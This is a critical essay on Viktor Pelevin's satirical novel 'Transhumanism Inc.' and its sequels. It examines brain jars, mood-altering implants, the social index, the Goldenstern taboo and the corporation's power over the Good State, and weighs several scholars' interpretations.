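# Viktor Pelevin's "Transhumanism Inc." on rule by algorithm, censorship and corporate power

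## What is "Transhumanism Inc.", and what world does it describe?

"Transhumanism Inc." is a satirical science-fiction novel in seven linked stories by the Russian writer Viktor Pelevin. The Moscow publisher Eksmo released it in August 2021. Some centuries from now, a corporation called TRANSHUMANISM INC. keeps the brains of the very rich alive in underground containers, while nearly everyone else lives above ground with a chip in the head. The title refers to transhumanism, a movement whose supporters hope to use technology to overcome the body's natural limits, including death. In *Kondycja człowieka*, Pańkowska draws attention to the novel's less hopeful definition, that technology may take people out of the human condition in any direction, up or down.

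### The author and the book

Pelevin, born in Moscow in 1962, trained as an electrical engineer. He has published books since 1991, and almost one a year since 2003. First print runs come to 100,000 copies, according to Gateway to Russia's *Why is Viktor Pelevin Russia's MAIN writer today?*, yet he gives no readings and signs no books. He stopped appearing in public in the early 2000s, then gave interviews only by e-mail, and then gave none. The photographs in circulation are about twenty years old, and rumour has it that ghostwriters or an AI produce the novels. His fiction is therefore almost the only source for his views on artificial intelligence. The old interviews add little, and the one quoted by Liu and Wang (2025), in *Интерпретация научно-фантастического романа В. Пелевина «Transhumanism Inc.» с точки зрения «природы-текста»*, is about his writing method. In it, Pelevin compares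 writing without a plan to a walk through a forest at night.

Critics have treated characters as Pelevin's spokesmen. Liu and Wang read Sharaban-Mukhlyuev, a fictional Russian writer in the novel, as an alter ego who lets Pelevin express his own ideas under cover, but they cite no statement by Pelevin in support. A character's views on implants or progress are evidence about that character and the world that formed him, and it would be rash to treat them as more than that. Pelevin has also made fun of the search for messages. In a mock-legal notice at the front of *KGBT+*, the first sequel, he classes any attempt to find hints or parallels as "subconscious sabotage" and cites article 83.34 of the criminal code of the Good State, his name for the future Russia.

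Liu and Wang count "Transhumanism Inc." as Pelevin's eighteenth novel, though it is the nineteenth if "The Art of Light Touches" (2019), a book of novellas, is counted as a novel. Eksmo published "Transhumanism Inc." in September 2021, and Liu and Wang report that it took first place in sales within a week. That claim comes from Eksmo, which had an interest in promoting the book, and Liu and Wang do not say which ranking it refers to. The organisers of New Horizons, a Russian literary prize, list the novel among the nominees. Gallerix's *"TRANSHUMANISM INC." by Victor Pelevin, summary*, an automatically translated online synopsis, says it was shortlisted in 2022, but this is less certain than the nomination.

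There appears to be no full English translation. A bookseller with prices in pounds lists the 608-page Russian edition on its page *Transhumanism Inc*. Viktoria Malik and Isaac Sligh have translated an extract from "iPhuck 10", a much-praised Pelevin novel of 2017, and on the page *Viktor Pelevin's iPhuck 10* they invite publishers to ask about the rights. There is some scholarship in English, including Lina Steiner's chapter on nihilism and gnosticism in "Transhumanism Inc.", which is in an essay collection listed by Schweitzer Online. The novel's coinages have no settled English forms, however, and Bro Kukurator, the ruler of the Good State, also appears as "bro-curator".

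### Seven stories in one setting

Pańkowska accepts "novel" only as a convention and prefers the Russian label *roman v rasskazakh*, a novel in stories. Sabourin (2024), in *Третият Рим*, calls the book a collection of novellas. Either description fits, since each story has its own time and place but all share the same world and some of the characters recur. Aton Goldenstern, the public face of the corporation, appears throughout. Bro Kukurator appears in the fourth story and returns as the main character of the seventh. Most of the action takes place in what used to be Russia, but it moves to Japan in "The Duel" ("Поединок").

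The first story, which Gallerix calls "Goldenstern Everything", opens among the living. Its heroine is a young woman with a worldly aunt. In a passage Liu and Wang quote, the aunt tells her that any girl of eighteen thinks the world is a theatre and she is playing Juliet, when in fact it is a shooting range and people are the targets. Liu and Wang observe that Pelevin puts little effort into building up a hero and a great deal into the surroundings, so that the society emerges from a string of different characters. That seems right, and it is a reason to describe the setting before any one plot.

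### Life above ground

The novel is set in the year 206 of Green Power. Liu and Wang place the events about 300 years in the future, which fits if the calendar begins roughly a century after the book came out. People have given up carbon and, with it, most visible machinery, so carts fill the streets and most work is done by hand. The blurb, which the bookseller kniga.lv reproduces in English, describes a green post-carbon civilisation shrunk to the size of a service staff, in an "archaic-futuristic world of the victorious matriarchy". The phrase "service staff" is important because the economic role of the people on the surface is to look after the people underground.

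Pańkowska warns against taking the rural calm at face value, because the return to simplicity brought back feudalism and legalized slavery. Biorobots have taken the place of serfs. A passage she quotes from the novel defines such a "helper" as an organism based on the human genome and run by a special chip in the brain. It is cheap, easy to replace and quick to learn household tasks, but it lacks the higher nervous functions, "everything that we call 'identity'". Characters also use the old Russian word *kholop*, meaning a bondsman. The biorobots smile blissfully as they do farm work and as they go to their deaths. Their owners treat them cruelly and excuse it by saying that biorobots feel neither emotion nor pain. Pańkowska's conjecture that the designers removed some "gene of objection" from the genome fits this portrayal.

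Technology therefore survives out of sight, much of it in people's heads. Citizens must have an implanted chip that alters perception and mood, and must wear a kukukha, a collar that reads coded tags nearby and passes signals to the chip. Wandering minstrels at the very bottom of society have neither. According to Liu and Wang, the rich also rent the bodies of the living, using their brains and eyes to perceive the outside world.

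The novel's mixture of old Russia and new gadgets has a precedent in Vladimir Sorokin's "Day of the Oprichnik" (2006), with which critics sometimes compare it. In Sorokin's book, a future Russia has returned to a sixteenth-century order behind a wall, with total control and modern electronics. Pelevin adds a second population living below the first. Skoropanova, in *The Phenomenon of Transhumanism in Contemporary Russian Prose*, describes the posthuman future in such fiction as having AI, nanotechnology and genetic medicine but being socially and morally unchanged. The Good State has gone somewhat backward, since it has a form of bondage that Russia abolished in the nineteenth century.

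### Life in the jars

An instructor in the novel explains that the corporation preserves brains rather than bodies because no one can make a body last forever, even by replacing organs, cleaning out the blood vessels and lengthening the telomeres (the chromosome caps that shorten with age). Technicians can, however, give brain cells immortality "or something close to it". When a client's body dies, the corporation puts the brain into a container of physiological solution and connects it to life support and a network. The containers are kept in guarded underground vaults in Nevada, far from the Good State whose rulers use them.

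A brain in this condition has no eyes, ears or skin, so the machines send it electrical impulses like those that nerves carry. These give the client smells, colours and tastes, and also thoughts, beauty, love and hatred. Liu and Wang trace the breakthrough to a third generation of brain chips, which made it possible to connect a brain to outside networks and simulate a body and a world around it.

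Pańkowska compares this with mind uploading, the transhumanist proposal to scan the contents of a mind and transfer them to a digital medium. The comparison is loose, because an uploaded mind would no longer be in its brain, whereas Pelevin's clients keep their biological brains, which need constant care and are in the corporation's custody. Alexander Belyaev's "Professor Dowell's Head", which Pańkowska also names, is a closer precedent. It is a Soviet science-fiction story of the 1920s about a severed head kept alive in a laboratory.

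Jar life has ten tiers, and money or power determines a client's place among them. On the upper tiers, clients can take nonhuman forms, such as a fairy-tale bird, a magic dragonfly or a deep-sea fish in an ocean of its own design. At the highest levels, a client can become moonlight, or a being of radiant energy at war with creatures just as strange. Bro Kukurator prefers a simpler fantasy, a private Eden where he plays Adam and regularly visits Eve.

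In the last story he opens a door beneath the apple tree there and finds himself backstage. Among other things, he discovers a plastic figure of Hamlet with dust on its eyes, the back of its head cut open and its skull empty. The jar in its hand contains bubbles and something green and glowing, the only signs of life in the scene. Liu and Wang read the figure as an example of how people of the green era preserve their dead, by replacing the tissues with plastic.

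### What immortality costs

Clients lease their places in the jars for a term, and a higher tier brings a longer term and better service. Liu and Wang write that a client with enough money can live indefinitely, because neurons in the novel do not age as other cells do. Gateway to Russia, describing the series, says the artificial paradise ends when the account is empty. Pańkowska writes that the corporation then disconnects the brain from the apparatus, and the client dies for good.

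Clients can still earn money, or lose everything, after they move underground. Their main link with the physical world is financial. They carry out transactions from inside their jars, and TRANSHUMANISM INC. takes the profits. In Pańkowska's reading, a brain lasts as long as it remains useful in this way. She concludes that clients in the novel cannot buy immortality, only "slow agony in a jar". That is a harsh description of someone who spends his days as moonlight, but she is right that what is called eternal life is a contract with an end date.

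A pun in the Russian text conveys this point. *Banka* means "jar" and *bank* means "bank", and in some grammatical cases the two words are identical, so *v banke* can mean either "in a jar" or "in a bank". Someone who lives in a jar is called a *bankir*, a banker. Pańkowska is certain that the resemblance is deliberate. The pun is lost in English, and translation software can pick the wrong meaning, as in kniga.lv's English version of the blurb, which reads "not everyone will be allowed into the bank".

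### Earlier novels and sequels

Pelevin had been writing about digital technology for a decade by 2021. Dinu (2025), in *The Algorithm as Author*, lists six novels on the subject, beginning with "S.N.U.F.F." (2011), in which wars serve as entertainment. The title of "Love for Three Zuckerbrins" (2014) fuses the names of Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Sergey Brin of Google. In that novel, the technology giants have become sacred beings, and algorithms are both a religion and a means of social control. The central character of "iPhuck 10", Porfiry Petrovich, is a police algorithm that investigates crimes and writes detective novels. Dinu points out that Pelevin invented the character five years before the release of ChatGPT. At the end of the novel, a stronger AI, Janna, absorbs Porfiry into her own code.

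Dinu sees a change of attitude in these books. In the cyberpunk fiction of the 1980s, technology typically threatened people from outside, whereas Pelevin's characters have it inside them and think with it. The implants of "Transhumanism Inc." fit her argument well. Her one-line summary of the novel, that human identity migrates into a virtual world of avatars, fits less well because it describes the jars and omits the majority of people, who never reach one.

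The 2021 book began a series, and critics' labels for it have changed as it has grown. Sabourin (2024) calls it a trilogy of "Transhumanism Inc.", "KGBT+" (2022) and "Journey to Eleusis" (2023). Pańkowska calls it a tetralogy, with "Krut" (2024) as the fourth part. bb.lv's *Bookshelf* (2025) counts "A Sinistra" (2025) as the fifth, and Elkan (2026), in *От иронии к искренности*, agrees that these five novels share one universe.

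The sequels tell new stories in the same setting. "KGBT+" is the life story of a star who streams his performances from brain to brain, and it includes advice for ambitious beginners and an account of nearly a century in a jar prison. In "Krut", according to Dinu, implants and mental control are political tools. Gateway to Russia names two main characters of the series: Marcus Sorgenfrei, an operative whose brain is itself in a jar, and his superior, Admiral-Bishop Lomas. In "A Sinistra", Lomas's operative goes to a simulated sixteenth-century Italy to find out where brains are disappearing to. According to bb.lv, that book has less satire on feminists and crypto-investors, and Elkan sees in it a turn from irony towards sincerity and Christian themes. Pelevin's 2026 novel, "The Return of Bluebeard", is not part of the series.

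## How do the implant and the kukukha control thought and speech?

In "Transhumanism Inc.", the implant and the kukukha together change what a person likes and dislikes. A score called the social index then gives her a reason to watch what she says. Her changed preferences are harder to notice than the pressure on her speech because she experiences them as her own taste.

### From the code to the feeling

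Goods and people both carry QQ codes, which are machine-readable tags. Pańkowska regards the tagging of people as their complete conversion into merchandise. When the kukukha picks up a code, it signals the implant, which responds with neurotransmitters. These chemicals, which carry signals between nerve cells, change how the wearer feels about the tagged person or thing. According to Gallerix, rich people become more attractive, advertised products more desirable and taboo subjects repulsive. It is less clear how a taboo subject triggers the response, since a topic of conversation has no tag.

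Gallerix's synopsis is a weaker source than the novel itself, but Pańkowska describes the same mechanism of head, collar and implant, and adds that Open Brain supervises it directly. Liu and Wang treat the kukukha and the QQ code as one device, a kind of future smartphone, which obscures the fact that the collar reads the code.

Liu and Wang also write that the corporation broadcasts advertising straight into the brain. In the first story, the eighteen-year-old heroine, Manya, has a lesson at her lyceum on the "three branches" of transhumanism. One branch is the social implant, which uses hormones to heighten perception for the benefit of whoever pays. On this account, an advertiser pays to change how customers feel about a product and doesn't need to put slogans or pictures in their heads. A wearer looking at two similar coats would like the advertised one better. The codes remind Pańkowska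 of Frédéric Beigbeder's novel "99 francs" (2000), an attack on the advertising trade that predicts advertisers will one day tattoo a barcode on people's wrists. Unlike Pelevin's advertisers, Beigbeder's still have to persuade people.

Pańkowska believes that the system steers political choices as well as purchases. Skoropanova writes that the implants remove discontent and keep people loyal, helped by the false hope of earning a free place in a jar through special merit. She also reads the title as a pun on "trance", the stupor into which the corporate media put their audience. Neither critic quotes a scene in which an implant changes somebody's politics, so the case for political control rests on their reading of the whole book and is weaker than the case for the effect on taboo subjects.

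### The father's lesson

Manya learns how the devices work from her father, a second-tier client who talks to her by phone from his jar. In Gallerix's translation, he calls the effect "social backlighting". He tells her that the system writes people's thoughts, so nobody reads them. He also says that certain topics seem obscure because they are unauthorised, though not forbidden.

The remark about writing reverses the usual fear of mind-reading. A censor who reads minds has to wait for a hostile thought, find it and act on it. If the implant has already made the subject unpleasant, the thought is unlikely to get far, and there is nothing to find. The distinction between forbidden and unauthorised topics works similarly. People at least learn from a ban that there is something to know, and the ban can make it attractive, as Tsymbalyuk (2025) observes of Russian swearing and the young in *Сакральное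 и профанное*. A topic that merely seems obscure arouses no such curiosity, and Manya would assume that she just wasn't interested in it.

The father may not be reliable, since he has a stake in the system and his life depends on the corporation's equipment. Liu and Wang write that the devices digitise nervous activity, and Pańkowska mentions looking into people's minds, both of which would involve some reading. They cite no passage that contradicts him, but the social index does react to what people say, so something must be collecting information. The safest conclusion is that the implant can work without reading thoughts, though someone may still read them.

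Manya takes all this as an ordinary lesson and is proud of her father for knowing it. Understanding the mechanism does not free her from it, and she does not seem to want to be free. Her father is no better placed to judge, because the corporation's machines supply everything he sees and hears and some of what he thinks.

### The forbidden word

The clearest example of a repellent subject is the name Goldenstern. People who want to avoid it say "the GSh-word", after the consonants that begin its two halves in Russian. Passages that Tsymbalyuk collected from the novel show that the word has become a general-purpose obscenity. It appears in graffiti on frozen concrete, in various grammatical cases, among rude drawings. Manya used to write on the same walls but never wrote the GSh-word, because she did not come from that sort of family. Elsewhere a speaker says she would not repeat it in decent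 company.

The aversion is also physical. Manya feels an unpleasant spasm in her stomach whenever she hears or says "Goldenstern". Saying the approved substitute, "the Beautiful", gives her pleasure, as though a balloon were inflating in her belly and rising to a golden dome in her mind that she had not known about. The quoted sentences do not name the implant as the cause, but it is the obvious explanation given what her father has told her. The two sensations train her to avoid the name and use the substitute.

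Tsymbalyuk offers two models for the taboo. One is the old fear of naming a god or a dangerous animal, which led Russians to call the bear "master" or "clubfoot". The other is the English "n-word", whose form "GSh-word" copies. To support the second, he cites an insult elsewhere in the novel that contains the word "black", followed by a note that foreign editions cross it out. He gives more weight to the magical explanation, which does account for the flattering substitute, since gods often have one. The form of the abbreviation is also good evidence that Pelevin is mocking the modern convention. But that convention grew out of a long history of oppression, as Tsymbalyuk acknowledges, whereas the GSh-word protects the richest man on the planet.

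### The "Lament of Goldenstern"

The taboo is most revealing in a scene at New Year 206, when wandering minstrels come to the Siberian farm of Manya's aunt. The minstrels don't have the devices, so they have no social index to lose. They sing the "Lament of Goldenstern", a mock folk epic in which Goldenstern lures the rulers of every country into jars and then reigns over the world. (Gallerix calls the song antisemitic; whether Pelevin is parodying the antisemitic myth or repeating it is a separate question.) The minstrels say the forbidden word on purpose. Their hosts make a show of driving them out, as both sides expect, and the hosts' social index goes up.

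Manya is supposed to be outraged, but she starts discussing the substance of the matter, says the word three times herself, and sees her index fall.

The hosts are using a well-known trick, which a passage early in the book calls "lifehack number one". The easiest way to raise one's index quickly is to be indignant when someone nearby says the GSh-word. Liu and Wang show from the text that people live to raise their index and that the reward is a personal jar. The quoted passages give no scale for the index and no total that would earn a jar. If the hosts feel the same spasm as Manya, some of their disgust may be real, but they also have a good reason to express it loudly.

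This is a strange form of censorship because the hosts need the minstrels. Nobody can be indignant about a word that nobody says, so the taboo keeps the word in circulation. It discourages Manya's response, which is to treat the song as a set of claims that might be true or false. One of these claims, in a line quoted by Liu and Wang, is that rulers moved their brains into jars long ago, which is true in the novel. The hosts earn their points without considering whether the claims are true. The system rewards outrage and penalises discussion, even by people who don't want to attack anyone.

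Manya said the word three times, and a simpler explanation of her loss is that the system deducts points for the word itself, whatever the speaker means by it. Gallerix's account of the scene fits either rule. Both would affect discussion in much the same way, because it is hard to examine a claim about Goldenstern without naming him, and the approved substitute for his name includes praise.

### Does anyone punish the speaker?

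Liu and Wang write that those who try to talk about Goldenstern face strict punishment. They quote nothing from the novel to support this, and the passages Tsymbalyuk quotes suggest a milder regime. In the first story, the kukukha senses, the implant alters desire, and the index keeps score. At the farm, Manya says the word three times in front of witnesses and loses points, but the scene shows no ordinary punishment such as arrest, a fine or a beating.

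The other passages are consistent with this. More than halfway through the book, probably in a later story, someone warns a companion not to say the GSh-word because it will "spoil your karma". Tsymbalyuk takes this to mean a fall in the social rating. Manya also has the spasm when she only hears the name, so it cannot be a punishment for speaking.

Pańkowska's account is closer to Liu and Wang's. She writes that only the minstrels can criticise the authorities in public without legal consequences, which implies that other people would face some. She may be right, since the Good State has a criminal code, at least in the mock-legal notice that opens "KGBT+", and criticism of the government need not carry the same penalty as Goldenstern's name. For the name, the text supports aversion and a lower score, so "strictly punished" is too strong unless it refers to the score. A low score could still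 be a heavy loss in a society where people hope a high score will earn them a jar.

Manya does come to a violent end when kidnappers throw her down an abandoned mine near the farm, but Gallerix explains this as something other than a penalty for what she said. As she falls, Goldenstern speaks to her through her implant, and she realises that she is Goldenstern, who has been living a human life in a simulation for the pleasure of waking up from it. He has also been playing her father, her aunt and the minstrels.

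This ending makes the first story harder to use as evidence, since the hosts' outrage and Manya's lost points were part of one man's entertainment. Tsymbalyuk still applies his conclusions about the forbidden word to the whole world of the novel. That seems reasonable, because the simulation imitates ordinary human life and the later warning about karma suggests that the same rule holds outside it.

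### Is an AI listening?

Readers today may well imagine an AI that listens to every conversation and decides which remarks deserve points, and the novel's world has the technology for it. Liu and Wang quote a sentence in which TRANSHUMANISM INC. is the only organisation on the planet allowed to build AI with a "cognitivity" above three megaturings, an invented unit whose name recalls the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

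The passages about the index and the forbidden word, however, do not mention an AI moderator. Something must register that Manya has said the word and that her aunt's household is angry. QQ codes cannot do this, because they identify people and objects rather than sentences. A device that recognised one name and a raised voice could produce the scene at the farm without understanding the "Lament" or Manya's remarks about it. The control is plainly automatic, in that no official has to be present, but claiming that an intelligent system judges what people say would go beyond the book.

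### Gaps in the system

The minstrels are the most obvious gap in this control. Their Russian name, *skomorokhi*, was also the name of wandering performers who worked in Rus from the eleventh century. The authorities harassed those performers for bawdy songs and comments on public life, until the Church brought about a ban in the second half of the seventeenth century. Pańkowska sees Pelevin's minstrels as symbols of lost freedom. They are homeless and live outside the law, but they alone have kept the right to decide for themselves, and their role is to speak the truth, even if they have made a living out of it.

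The scene at the farm supports only part of this. Nobody adjusts the minstrels' feelings, and they can sing what they like. But their listeners can improve their own scores by throwing them out, so the minstrels' freedom does the system no harm. The "Lament" is right that the rulers are in jars, but its story of a single villain who lured them there is a conspiracy myth.

Manya, who does have an implant, finds another gap. Her mother has hidden a listening device in her room, and Manya detects it with a pirated app. She breaks into her mother's e-mail and gets the access code. While her mother sleeps in a cryo-chamber, Manya orders an identical device and installs it in her mother's bedroom, so each can spy on the other.

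This is ordinary domestic spying with equipment that apparently anyone can order, and it requires neither the implant nor the social index. It suggests that Manya's mother has no access to whatever the corporation knows about her daughter. The pirated app also shows that a person with an implant can run unlicensed software and break into an account without the devices stopping her. The implant and the kukukha have not suppressed Manya's curiosity and cunning, at least where her mother is concerned. She uses this freedom to copy the surveillance, though she could have thrown the spying device away.

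### Programming from infancy

A passage near the end of the book, on page 578 of the first edition, describes a kind of control that needs no electronics. Judging by its position, it belongs to the seventh story, the one about Bro Kukurator. The speakers are vampires, whom Pelevin brought over from his earlier novels "Empire V" and "Batman Apollo". They say they have programmed human beings from infancy through "various indoctrinations". They live on the energy that people give off while trying to make themselves comfortable and outwit everyone else, which they sum up as "we drink the meaning of your life".

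Pańkowska explains that in the earlier novels the vampires bred human beings to produce *bablos*, a drink made from the energy that people waste in pursuing money. This requires only the brain. The body is a weak component, and connecting the brain to information technology increases the yield. Pańkowska therefore concludes that everyone in the novel is a puppet, including the clients in the jars. Her conclusion depends on believing the vampires, who have good reason to exaggerate their power. Still, their method resembles the father's description of the implant, because it gives people wants that they take for their own. It also works on people without implants. The minstrels have no chips in their heads, but they were children once and they sing for money, so by the vampires' account they are puppets too.

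## Who rules, the corporation or the state, and what justifies it?

TRANSHUMANISM INC. has more power than the Good State. The Good State has a ruler, a party, generals and a criminal code, but the ruler lives inside the corporation's equipment, and his own intelligence service has to find out who owns the corporation. Most people seem to put up with this because they hope to get a jar themselves.

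### The three-megaturing limit

Only TRANSHUMANISM INC. may build AI above three megaturings. The passage that Liu and Wang quote gives no scale for the unit, so we can't tell how capable a three-megaturing machine would be. The next sentence of the passage is about connecting a brain to an outside network that imitates both a body and a world. Pelevin presumably puts the two together because only a machine above the limit can sustain this imitation. If so, the rule about AI also gives the corporation a monopoly on life after death, because even if a rival learned to keep a brain alive in fluid, it couldn't give that brain a simulated body or world.

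The EU's AI Act of 2024 also sets a threshold, though neither Pelevin nor these critics make the comparison. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model takes on extra duties, whereas in the novel every developer but one has to stop above three megaturings.

It is unclear who permits the corporation's monopoly, though a treaty between governments is the natural guess. Governments can usually withdraw a permission they have granted, but the rulers in this world are in jars themselves and would risk their own life support by voting to end the monopoly.

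### Open Brain

The sources disagree about who runs the implants. Liu and Wang write that TRANSHUMANISM INC. supplies the whole population with implants and kukukhas, and they leave Open Brain out. According to Gallerix's *Viktor Pelevin’s "KGBT+" Summary*, Open Brain manages the implants of living people, while TRANSHUMANISM INC. stores the brains of the wealthy. Gallerix's account is better, because Open Brain also directly supervises the implants in the first novel. Open Brain's legal form is less certain, since Gallerix calls it a corporation in one synopsis and a foundation in the other.

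The disagreement matters less if the Good State's generals are right that Open Brain and TRANSHUMANISM INC. have the same owner. Open Brain would then deal with people while their bodies last, and TRANSHUMANISM INC. would take over those who can pay.

The corporation has other powers usually associated with a state. Skoropanova writes that the biggest corporations, above all TRANSHUMANISM INC., own the mass media. She also describes Marcus Sorgenfrei, the hero of "A Sinistra", as an employee of the corporation's secret service.

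### The Good State

The Good State exists after the "carbon wars", a period of environmental disasters and fighting that left abandoned mines, bunkers and windmills across Eurasia. Its ruling party is the Serdobol-Bolsheviks. Sabourin expands the name as Socialist Eurasian Revolutionary Democrats-Conservatives (Bolsheviks), which claims most of the political spectrum for one party. The Russian initials of the first four words spell *serd*, and the whole word plays on *serdobolny*, "compassionate" or "soft-hearted", which the historical Bolsheviks were not. Skoropanova finds a similar joke in "Zlobro Doblo", which scrambles the Russian words for evil and good. She takes it as a sign that this society passes each off as the other. The name "Good State" may be deceptive in the same way.

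Liu and Wang describe the country as a mostly clean, green civilisation with a dominant matriarchy, but the matriarchy is hard to find at the top. The ruler's title begins with "Bro", he plays Adam in his private Eden, and a later leader, in "KGBT+", is "the Fatherland's Uncle". Women do seem to be in charge above ground, at least in the first story, where Manya's aunt has the farm and her mother keeps watch on the household while her father is in a bunker in Nevada. In the blurb on kniga.lv, leaders, oligarchs and "architects of the world order" go to the jars, and the victorious matriarchy is mentioned among those who stay behind, so women may have won power over the part of the world that the most powerful men had already left.

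The state still has real power over its citizens. Sabourin shows that in "KGBT+" a man can receive a summons to report at ten in the morning for a beating with rods because he missed a military muster. A special school trains "Praetorians", members of a security service with broad powers. In the first novel, Bro Kukurator also has a unique national weapon.

The party also spends heavily on propaganda. Sabourin quotes a description of a "media-valkyrie", a woman with a shaved, tattooed head and scars from three extra chips. The party pays such women enormous sums to warm up the population's "reptilian brain". This is odd, because nearly everyone in the country has a mood-altering implant. Open Brain controls the implants, so the party probably has to win people over without them. But "KGBT+" came out seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Sabourin recognises the Kremlin's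 television propagandists in this figure. The detail may reflect the propaganda of 2022 more than any plan for how the Good State works.

### A ruler in someone else's jar

According to Gallerix, the jar of Bro Kukurator, the head of state, is on the eighth of ten tiers, so even he does not have the highest rank. His dependence on the corporation matters more than his rank. Skoropanova writes that TRANSHUMANISM INC. controls the whole process of immortality. Its machines keep Bro Kukurator alive and supply everything he perceives, presumably including his generals. The corporation could kill him by neglecting its work, or change his policy by altering a briefing before it reaches him.

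Neither the critics nor Gallerix's synopses describe the corporation doing this, and it might never need to, because a ruler who understood his position would be careful without any threat. His weapon doesn't help him much, since an attack on the vault in Nevada would destroy his own brain. His state's sovereignty is doubtful because, although he can have a citizen beaten, he cannot safely give an order to the company that keeps him alive.

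Liu and Wang go too far when they write that nation states no longer matter in the novel because Goldenstern governs everything. The Good State still has an army and a security service. The corporation also needs the surface for workers, customers for its advertisers and future clients, and it relies on the Good State to keep these people in order. The two therefore depend on each other, though unequally, because the corporation could replace Bro Kukurator more easily than he could find another jar.

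"KGBT+" gives further reasons to doubt that living in a jar makes a ruler secure. General Sudoplatonov reports to Bro Kukurator in the first novel but leads the country as the "Fatherland's Uncle" in the second. Gallerix does not explain the change, but Bro Kukurator's claim to something like eternal life evidently did not keep him in office. Other clients are in danger too, since Skoropanova mentions that jar-dwellers in the second novel get rid of a competitor called Rockefeller.

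Kay, the star performer who narrates "KGBT+", spends eighty-two years in what the book's blurb calls a jar prison. The technology that rewards some people can therefore also be used to punish others for longer than a normal lifetime. If TRANSHUMANISM INC. stores the prisoners' brains as it stores everyone else's, the courts of the Good State need its equipment to carry out their longest sentences.

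Another episode in Kay's career shows how hard it is to tell the two powers apart. He tries to kill his producer, Lucefeodor, with a Praetorian combat drone. Lucefeodor takes control of the drone, destroys it, and puts Kay into "slave mode", which forcibly controls him through his nervous system. Gallerix connects Lucefeodor with "structures far higher" than show business, and Sabourin writes that the secret services are his handlers. The state weapon did not help Kay, but because Lucefeodor may work for the state himself, the scene is poor evidence that the corporation has beaten the state.

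### Goldenstern and Rosencrantz

At a meeting with Bro Kukurator and General Shkuro, General Sudoplatonov reports that financial intelligence has discovered who really owns TRANSHUMANISM INC. and Open Brain. The owner is a man called Rosencrantz, the second founder, who supposedly retired three centuries ago. He now holds all the rights and votes in the company. The generals know almost nothing else about him, including where he came from and what he looks like. Gallerix recounts this scene alongside Manya's story, but it probably belongs later in the book, since Liu and Wang place Bro Kukurator's first appearance in the fourth story.

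The names come from "Hamlet", where the king employs the courtiers Rosencrantz and Guildenstern to spy on the prince. Pelevin has altered Guildenstern's name to include "gold". A reader who remembers the play may have wondered from the start where Rosencrantz was. The date of Rosencrantz's retirement is also suggestive. The novel is set about 300 years in the future, so he would have left the business at roughly the time Pelevin was writing. But both figures are round, and Sudoplatonov has little information.

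If the report is true, the taboo described in the first story protects the wrong man, since Goldenstern has no vote in the company. Rosencrantz doesn't need such protection because hardly anyone has heard of him. Goldenstern is the obvious target for any remaining anger at the corporation, but he cannot change its policy.

Goldenstern's way of life also suits a figurehead better than a manager, because he regularly forgets who he is, and it would be hard to run the most powerful company on Earth that way. In the first story he has just spent a human lifetime as Manya. At the end of the novel, in a passage quoted by Liu and Wang, he begins another descent into "narrow and blind human meanings" to forget what he understood a minute earlier.

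Skoropanova agrees that Goldenstern, whom people worship as the holder of the corporation's shares, is a front for the real masters of the planet, who do not want to be seen. But she refers to masters in the plural, whereas Sudoplatonov names one man. The vampires of the last story, who claim to have programmed humanity from infancy, are the obvious candidates for a larger group. Neither Skoropanova nor Gallerix says whether Rosencrantz is one of them. Rosencrantz could be another front, and Bro Kukurator cannot easily check, since even the general's report reaches him through the corporation's machines.

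### What the schools teach

Manya's lyceum class on the "three branches of transhumanism" presents the jars as the outcome of a long scientific effort. Researchers first tried to keep a head alive without its body, then sustained life in slices of brain and later in a whole brain. Finally, they replaced all sensory signals with artificial impulses from the neural networks of TRANSHUMANISM INC. Pupils who accept this account will conclude that immortality is possible and that only one company sells it.

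The second branch is the social implant, and the school openly teaches the class that the implant serves whoever pays. Gallerix does not describe the third branch. It may be the biorobot, which also runs on a chip in the brain, but that is a guess. The school's openness about the implant is surprising, since the system depends on people not noticing certain things. Presumably the school can be this open because a pupil like Manya hears a description of how the world works and sees no reason to object.

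Elsewhere the novel describes history less respectfully, as "simply the past assigned to people", with one version for today, another for yesterday and another to come tomorrow. Liu and Wang take this as Pelevin's own view, but their only evidence is the novel. The quotation is a fair description of what happens in Manya's classroom. Another passage describes humanity at the end of its history, with immortal elites underground, mortal service staff above, windmills, horses and chips in the brains of "animals working for the oligarchy". These facts are close to those in the lesson, but the lyceum treats them as an achievement.

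The book's marketing connects the implant with Silicon Valley. Promotional copy on the bookseller's page *Transhumanism Inc* begins with Elon Musk's company putting a "neural network" into a pig's skull "last year", and asks what will happen when everyone has to have such an implant, "for our own good, of course". Musk's company, Neuralink, showed the pig in August 2020, a year before the novel came out. Its chip recorded signals from the animal's brain through electrodes and was much less capable than the novel's implants. The copy shows how the book was sold to Russian readers and should not be treated as a statement by Pelevin about Musk.

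### Immortality as a product and a reward

The "kind of paradise for the wealthy" that Gateway to Russia describes also serves as an incentive for everyone else. Skoropanova writes that moving from a world with death to one without it has become humanity's main social motivation. She calls it a service for billionaires because the price is so high, and everyone else can only hope to earn a jar through the social index. She considers that hope false, but it may still keep order. Someone who believed in even a very small chance of eternal life might behave well for a lifetime to get it, and offering that chance would cost the corporation almost nothing.

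Under these arrangements a family can serve as a tax break, as Manya's does for her father. He has two life-support units in Nevada, one in use and one as a backup. Jar-dwellers who support a living family above ground get a large tax discount, and Gallerix says her father needs his wife and daughter for that reason and not out of love. Manya, however, is proud of him and likes talking to him on the phone. Some authority must therefore be able to tax people in jars, though Gallerix does not say whether it is the Good State. The discount would also bring some of their money back to the surface.

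The end of the novel undermines the product that TRANSHUMANISM INC. sells. Goldenstern reads in an old text that he is to blame for neither his appearance nor his disappearance, since he is only an electrical flicker in a complicated biological lamp. The lamp has to believe that it is real for the flicker to have the right strength and colour. Liu and Wang call this a soothing pill for anyone alive. It is less soothing for the corporation's customers, because the self they paid a fortune to preserve was, according to the text, never more than a flicker.

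## Is the novel a critique of a digitally administered society?

Pelevin attacks a society that companies manage through codes, scores and implants, and the scholars who read "Transhumanism Inc." this way have plenty of textual support. But he has other targets too, and the ending of the first story makes it doubtful whether anyone in that story is oppressed.

### Manipulation, prison and old habits

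Pańkowska makes the strongest case for reading the novel as a critique of a digitally administered society. She calls its setting a world of virtual simulation and total manipulation, in which the will of the corporation replaces a person's own. She bases this mostly on the compulsory implants, collars, and codes on people as well as goods. She also lists Zamyatin's "We" and Huxley's "Brave New World" among the books Pelevin alludes to. In both of those, a government plans people's lives down to their pleasures, whereas in Pelevin's novel a company and its advertisers do most of that planning.

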